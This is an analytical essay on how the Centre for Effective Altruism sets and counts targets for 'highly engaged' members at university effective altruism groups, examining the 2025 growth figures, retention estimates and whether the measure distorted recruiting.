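The commenter's own evidence suggests that organisers did not adopt funnel-style recruitment. Organisers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania were usually "extremely aware" of the difference between engagement and competence, and tended to describe their goals as good research, good jobs and exciting new projects. The commenter had met only one organiser from Pennsylvania, and admitted that the others might talk differently to other people. These groups are also among those with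 the most support and experience, so a new organiser at a small university might well think less carefully about the difference.

Another reader, who had followed discussions of more than 100 candidates for EA jobs and grants, said these usually focused on how the person thinks, while alignment was mostly a box to tick. But this reader accepted that alignment is easier to measure, and so easier to target. A third reader had seen about five people hired as community builders, and thought they were held to a lower standard of reasoning than people hired for other jobs, while friendliness and familiarity with EA counted for more. If that is typical, it supports Hawking's worry about who recruits the next generation.

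### An organiser at Columbia

Banerjee (2023) described these pressures in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, after resigning as president of Columbia's EA group and leaving the movement. Three months after he got involved, EA organisations had flown him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat for community builders. He went home convinced that AI safety was the most important problem, but later decided that he had mostly absorbed this belief from the people around him, who rewarded him socially for expressing it.

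He then did something similar to others. In the last week of a fellowship he was running, he asked five students which problem they thought most pressing. Two said AI safety, two global health and one climate change. He urged the two who said AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, although neither had a background in AI. He did not follow up with the other three. After a retreat for students from four universities, he felt he had failed because he had not convinced anyone to take EA seriously, even though he knew this was not supposed to be the goal.

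This is close to Hawking's story about Alice and Bob, but it doesn't involve CEA's count. Banerjee sorted students by the conclusion they had reached, and nobody seems to have asked him for a number. He called his pay outrageously high, but it did not make him take the role more seriously, so he probably wasn't motivated by money either. He thought he might be overestimating the influence of facilitators, because people who become highly engaged often held similar views beforehand. Most of what he knew came from Columbia, and he admitted that he had written in anger.

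Some comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* relate more directly to measurement. One reader observed that a group can count new AI safety researchers far more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. A former organiser from another university was "quite certain" they could get CEA funding by pretending to prioritise AI safety, but was unwilling to lie.

The head of CEA's university groups team replied, without claiming to speak for CEA as a whole, that she shared the worry about how groups reason. She said the most common reason her team declined to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. Interviewers checked for this by putting counterarguments to applicants, though she acknowledged that some got through who shouldn't have. If the screening worked as she described,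 professing concern about AI safety would not have been enough to get funding. But the screening took place before organisers started, and Banerjee's complaint was mainly about what happened to them and their members afterwards.

### How strong is the case?

The criticism combines three claims: CEA made HEAs a target, organisers optimised for that target, and this drove away valuable people.

CEA's documents show that it set the target. It published a recruitment goal in 2021 and a benchmark for staff at focus universities, and *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* still includes an aim of eight or more highly engaged people per graduating class.

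The only evidence on whether organisers optimised for the measure is conflicting testimony. The most useful account comes from hbesceli (2026), who managed CEA's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli recalled that CEA decided on further funding mainly by looking at cases where a group member had landed a potentially impactful role. This gave organisers a strong incentive to push members towards careers that CEA would recognise, even when giving careers advice that was supposed to be open-minded. hbesceli now considers this a mistake, but finds it difficult to tell what effect it had.

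That is good evidence of an incentive, because it comes from someone who helped to create it. But the incentive was to produce people with impressive jobs, not HEAs, and hbesceli thinks measures of engagement distort groups less than measures of career changes do. An organiser from Lund, Sweden, replied that their group pursued a range of goals regardless of what would get it more CEA funding. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, acknowledged that every metric carries this kind of risk, but wanted metrics to show whether people were acting on EA ideas.

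Some organisers clearly tried to maximise the number of highly engaged people, and doing so was an explicit recommendation in the engagement-growth model. It is much less clear how many did, or whether they would have behaved differently if CEA had measured something else.

The claim that all this drove away valuable people depends on anecdotes and on Hawking's reasoning about incentives. Hawking described five people who had not joined, but only two had attended an EA event. One went to an introductory talk, found EA too all-consuming to half-join, and now works in a career that 80,000 Hours rates among the best. Several readers pointed out that she is doing what the movement hopes people will do. Of the three who had not attended an event, one had already decided that EA was a cult. Another had never heard of an event near her that suited her interests, so more outreach might have helped.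 The third was Hawking, who had been put off by an offer of walks with committee members and by rumours about the group.

People were also suspicious of EA before the measure existed. The founder of Yale's group met people in 2014 who thought EA was a scam, and in 2018 someone told a London organiser that EA's free books made it look like a cult. At a freshers' fair in Cambridge, organisers at a table near the EA one overheard about ten groups of three students calling EA a cult, out of 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed. That is at least 1–2%, since the organisers can't have overheard everybody.

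One commenter would not give much weight to a few 18-year-olds who had looked at a stall for a few minutes, and wanted to hear from capable people who shared some of EA's goals but had decided against taking part after careful thought. The Cambridge organiser replied that many of these students would become influential, and that more conscientious students would hear the jokes even if they didn't make them. Both points are reasonable, but an overheard joke can't show whether the person would have been good at the work, or whether a less pushy group would have won them over.

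Another reader doubted that EA had been selecting against good reasoning, since its members seemed to reason better than most people. A reply pointed out that EA's ideas could attract careful thinkers while some recruiting methods put some of them off. The reasoning ability of the people who stayed therefore can't show whether recruiting drove other careful thinkers away.

Some of the people who leave eventually return. Hawking got to know older EAs through a shared interest in rationality, found them interesting partly because they never tried to convert anyone, and gradually came to agree with some of their ideas. A commenter whom EA had put off at college said that she had eventually come back too. In cases like these, a bad first impression delays people's interest in EA by some years.

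## How does CEA use the measure now, and what can the figures show?

The label "HEA" is less common than it was, but CEA still counts highly engaged people and sets targets for them. SofiiaF, who was preparing to take over the EA group in Bath, asked on the Forum whether all HEAs were on the same path and whether anyone had a metric for them. Someone replied that people used the term less than they had a few years earlier and that many people who are quite involved in EA would not recognise it.

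### Eight a year, again

In October 2024 CEA announced that it was giving closer support to groups at ten pilot universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Their 15 organisers started working with mentors in July, over a month before organisers elsewhere, and CEA ran a planning retreat for them in Boston. By the 2026–27 academic year, it wanted each group to achieve the following consistently:

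- eight or more new highly engaged people a year, taking significant actions based on EA principles
- 50 or more students finishing an introductory fellowship
- 15 to 20 members attending EA conferences
- a documented process for handing over to new organisers

Eight was also CEA's benchmark for a Campus Specialist. The goal about handover may matter as much, because organisers graduate and one good year is weak evidence about the next. CEA wanted the pilot groups to match Stanford's group as it was in 2020 and Cambridge's as it was in 2021. In 2020 Stanford's group had a full-time organiser, a 13-person committee and 195 people in its introductory fellowships, but by early 2026 CEA was listing it among the groups CEA had revived.

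CEA did not want organisers to "naively optimize" for the goals, and said it could imagine changing its main metrics. It acknowledged that organisers had sometimes been over-zealous, but thought groups were now "pretty far from that world". For 2025–26 it wanted at least two groups to set an example in careful reasoning as well as community building, but did not say how it would judge their reasoning. It is therefore much easier for an organiser to tell whether the group has reached eight than whether it reasons well.

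The head of CEA's university groups team, commenting in a personal capacity on *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, said that most of the talented people EA wants are not at these few institutions. He estimated that the pilot had taken about 20% of his team's time since May, and that broader support for groups had taken at least 30%.

### The 2025 figures

CEA now counts highly engaged students as part of a larger model. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, sorted the people who use CEA's programmes into tiers:

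| Tier | Examples of what qualifies someone | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Exploring EA | Clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| 3: Actively involved | Finishing an introductory fellowship | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 4: Committing to impact | Attending EA Global, CEA's main conference, or being a highly engaged member of a supported group | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| 5: Actualizing impact | Having a high-impact job after using CEA's programmes | 2,250 | 2,700 |

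CEA was adding a first tier for people who have only heard of EA, and was still designing a sixth for the movement's leaders. Anyone in a higher tier also counts in the lower ones. Only the current year's activity counts towards tiers 2 to 4.

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84 at the pilot groups, and from about 200 to about 275 at the other groups CEA supports. The published table gives these increases as 233% and 135%, but the correct figures are about 133% and 38%. CEA seems to have expressed the 2025 figure as a percentage of the 2024 figure and put a plus sign in front. It made the same mistake with fellowship graduates at the pilot groups, who rose from 113 to 235, an increase of 108% rather than 209%. Most of the other rows are right, and the tier totals don't depend on these percentages.

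Highly engaged members make up only about 7% of the fourth tier, and most of the tier's measured growth came from EA Global, which had 649 more attendees than in 2024. Without the pilot groups' members, the tier would still have grown by about 25%. CEA's headline growth rate therefore provides very little information about student groups.

### Did the pilot groups reach eight?

Dividing 84 people among ten groups gives 8.4 each, which looks as though the groups reached their goal more than a year early. But the goal is for new people, and the 84 may include students who were already highly engaged in 2024. The number of new people depends on how many of the original 36 were still there:

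| Share of the 36 still counted in 2025 | New people | New people per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 4.8 |
| Half | 66 | 6.6 |
| None | 84 | 8.4 |

Even these averages assume there were still ten groups. Li and colleagues report that CEA increased the number of groups it supports through both programmes, but they don't say how many it added to each. An average could also hide large differences between groups, and the goal applies to every group.

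The fellowship figures suggest that the groups had not reached eight new highly engaged people each. With ten groups, 235 graduates is about 24 per group, less than half the goal of 50. CEA's goals imply one new highly engaged person for every six fellowship graduates, but the 2025 figures show more than one highly engaged member for every three. The 84 probably includes people from earlier years, though groups may instead have become much better at following up with graduates than CEA expected.

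In 2021, it was mostly CEA's own staff who decided which students counted. The 2026 report doesn't say who decides now, and it doesn't define a highly engaged member. It describes people in the fourth tier as starting to take substantial actions based on EA principles, perhaps without having made a significant contribution yet. Hannah, with her career plan, would probably fit that description.

If organisers had become much more generous about whom they counted, the ratio of highly engaged members to fellowship graduates should have risen sharply. At the pilot groups it rose only from 32% to 36%, so most of the growth in highly engaged members there probably came from running more and larger fellowships. At the other groups it rose from about 31% to 39%, while the number of graduates grew by 8%. That rise could reflect better follow-up, new groups that already had committed members, or looser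 judgements by organisers.

Highly engaged membership grew much faster at the pilot groups than at the other groups, which is some evidence that closer support works. But the pilot groups started from a low base, at universities CEA had picked for their graduates' track records, and they were already getting extra help for half of 2024. The other groups also had CEA's support, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without CEA's support.

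It was also easy to improve on 2024, when CEA "explicitly deprioritized" growing the community, according to its strategy for 2025 and 2026. One reader of the growth report asked for figures for each tier over more years, because a 25% rise is less impressive if engagement often rises or falls by 10% to 20%.

The report gives no cost per highly engaged student. Costs for fourth-tier programmes rose by 3%, but those programmes include EA Global. A cost per person can also depend heavily on which expenses are counted. In a comment, EA Netherlands put the cost for each of the 87 people who completed its introductory programme at about €149 for teaching and direct advertising, or €471 including brand work and staff time spent raising awareness.

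### Counting jobs instead

The fifth tier is closer to what CEA ultimately wants. It counts people who have a high-impact job this year, which CEA judges from public LinkedIn data, and who used CEA's programmes in the previous three calendar years. The 2025 figure is partly extrapolated because CEA's data supplier had a problem in November.

People can qualify for the tier with very little contact with CEA. For example, a biosecurity researcher who clicked a newsletter link in 2024 and kept the same job in 2025 would qualify. About 30% of the tier's growth came from people who already had high-impact jobs when they first used a CEA programme. CEA says that it does not claim to have caused the career changes, and that the tier leaves out donations and less recognisable kinds of high-impact work.

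The timing makes it even harder to credit CEA with the tier's growth. CEA thinks this growth mostly reflects its programmes in 2023 and 2024, when engagement with them was falling moderately. Yet it estimates that the tier grew by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025. The people getting these jobs may have become involved during the earlier expansion, or more of these jobs may have become available.

CEA's internal principle "Greater than Numbers" puts cost-effective impact ahead of numerical targets when the two conflict. As an example, CEA says it held back marketing for its board of jobs and other opportunities because the service wasn't ready to grow. The pilot programme is better evidence that CEA follows the principle, because the programme's 84 highly engaged members are less than 2% of the fourth tier, and a team that cared only about the total would have put the effort into selling more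 conference places.

For 2026 CEA set growth goals of 10% to 15%. From 2027 it plans to set more ambitious goals that focus on people who make contributions on the scale of a career change. Highly engaged students would then be a step towards the main target.

### What a headcount leaves out

People with the same label can differ a lot. Of the 86 cases CEA graded from its 2019 grants, 64 were weak, 19 moderate and 3 strong. One strong case was a technical researcher at an organisation focused on the long-term future. A group retreat had led them to new friends, relevant technical workshops and careers coaching. One moderate case was a student planning a master's degree and then a PhD, who would probably have chosen a lower-impact path without the group.

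An invented scale shows what this means for a count. Suppose a moderate case is worth ten weak ones and a strong case is worth 100. The 86 cases are then worth:

*(64 × 1) + (19 × 10) + (3 × 100) = 554*

Three people account for 54% of the value. If the groups had lost one of them and gained ten more weak cases, the headcount would have risen by nine while the value fell by 90. The real differences in value between people could be smaller, but CEA's case for spending millions on a campus assumed that a few graduates would be worth a lot.

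If the 84 pilot members of 2025 split in the same proportions, about three would be strong cases, 19 moderate and 62 weak. This is only a rough estimate and could easily be too generous. CEA got fewer responses to its 2019 survey than it expected, and people who valued their group were probably more likely to answer. CEA was also grading the results of its own grants. However, it thought later grants were more promising.

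### How many stay?

A student who becomes highly engaged at 20 and loses interest at 23 still counts once. CEA (2021) tried to estimate how many people stay involved from one year to the next, and got very different answers from different methods.

An automatic search that mostly matched email addresses found that 50–70% of people who had engaged with CEA's projects in 2020 did so again in 2021. Among 568 attendees of a virtual conference who said they had taken significant action, the figure was 58%. The true rate was almost certainly higher, because the search would miss anyone who changed their email address or stayed involved elsewhere.

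CEA then checked 129 attendees who had said they worked for EA organisations. The search had found 70% of them, and a staff member looked up the other 39 by hand. Six seemed to have left, which gives a retention rate of 95.3%. The attendees had jobs in the movement, so they were probably much less likely to leave than students.

A commenter, whose own earlier work CEA had cited, pointed to another of his estimates. By comparing when people said they had joined EA with how many were still answering its annual survey, he found that about 60% remained after four or five years. Here is what each rate would mean for 84 people:

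| Estimate | Implied yearly retention | Left of 84 after about five years |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic matching, people reporting significant action | 58% | 6 |
| Survey comparison | about 89% | about 50 |
| Hand check, staff of EA organisations | 95.3% | 66 |

The survey comparison is probably the best guide for students, though it covers people at every level of commitment.

CEA also calculated that it would need to follow 185 people to reliably detect a fall in retention from 95% to 90%, which would mean twice as many people were leaving. All the pilot groups together have fewer than half that number. Partly for this reason, CEA was leaning towards counting people who used its products instead of those who were "engaged" in a more subjective sense. Most of the 2025 model does this, but the count of highly engaged group members is one of the few parts that still rely on someone's judgement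 of a person.

### Could CEA have run an experiment?

None of these figures shows how many students would have become highly engaged without CEA. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they "aren't yet modeling counterfactual impact".

A commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's November 2021 update suggested choosing at random which applicants got conference places or coaching, and which shortlisted universities got organisers, so that CEA could compare those who got support with those who didn't. Another commenter liked the idea but thought that an organisation able to coach 250 of 500 applicants would lose the benefit of picking the best if it chose at random. The first commenter proposed giving places to the top 150, then drawing the other 100 at random from the 200 people nearest the cut-off. A third argued that this would lose very little of that benefit, because assessors can hardly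 tell such applicants apart.

I think the third commenter's reply largely answers the objection for coaching and conferences, but universities are harder because there are so few.

Suppose groups without support produce an average of four new highly engaged people a year, with a standard deviation of four. An experiment with ten supported and ten unsupported groups would reliably detect the effect of support only if support added about five people per group, more than doubling the average.

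In 2022, CEA said it had not prioritised such tests because it thought Open Philanthropy's survey and other evidence already showed the work was worth doing, so an experiment probably wouldn't change that decision. To improve its programmes, it preferred interviews, case studies and quick adjustments. These methods are sensible for improving a retreat but weaker for finding out whether it changed anyone's career, because interviewees can only guess what they would otherwise have done.

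### Evaluations that kept slipping

CEA was responding to a critic who had reviewed its community-building projects one by one for a contest on the Forum. The critic mainly complained that CEA rarely published evaluations and repeatedly postponed those it had promised. In November 2018, CEA planned to finish an impact review of Community Building Grants in the first half of 2019. It moved the date to about August, then to the end of the year, and in October 2019 said it did not plan to publish a review before the end of 2020. CEA said it had put other projects first and underestimated the work.

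The 86 case studies were the most useful evidence the critic could find on the grants, but even with them the critic could not tell how well the grants were working or whether CEA's other support for groups was better value. The critic acknowledged that CEA had become much more reliable since 2019. CEA replied that it evaluated its work internally and reported to its board and main funders, and that it was unsure whether public reports were worth the staff time.

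In its February 2026 progress report, CEA (2026) conceded that it still needed better evaluation to judge its overall cost-effectiveness. It had hired Rory Fenton in January to lead strategy and evaluation. When a reader of the growth report asked about career changes and funding, Fenton replied that measuring them was a top priority but that he was still learning the job. According to *Moving on from the EA Forum* (Cheng, 2026), by July he was also the interim head of the team responsible for CEA's online work.

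### Is growth a sign of health?

CEA also used the 2025 figures to answer claims that EA was dying. Its chief executive said "now we have receipts", recalling a journalist who had wanted to write that EA wasn't dead but lacked the data.

In May 2026 hbesceli replied that EA was dying in a way these figures could not show. hbesceli worried that EA had become less of an open question about how to do good and more of a route to conclusions its leaders had already reached. People who already share the movement's outlook are the easiest to recruit, so growth can make a community more uniform even if nobody intends it. hbesceli also thought that experienced members were drifting away because community building had little to offer them once they had a high-impact job.

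On this view, a rise from 36 to 84 is good news only if the groups those students join are working well. hbesceli would rather judge CEA by whether people in EA apply its principles, but accepts that this is much harder to measure.

hbesceli's evidence for the decline was mostly personal experience, along with a Twitter poll, and several people disputed it. One commenter compared EA groups to science lessons, in which a teacher can explain what scientists have found, encourage students to question it and still suggest a career in climate research. Another pointed to the 2024 EA Survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable but people who joined earlier were less satisfied. A third noted that the survey came too early to show the effects of CEA's growth strategy.

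Another commenter feared that EA would become a recruiting pipeline for the AI company Anthropic, and saw this as a reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Someone who thinks a job does harm will count a member taking it as a failure, even if the job is on CEA's list of high-impact jobs.

In a reply under hbesceli's post, McCurdy argued that a question doesn't help anyone if nobody acts on it. She also asked for any evidence that CEA's work was damaging the community's health, so that her team could take it into account.
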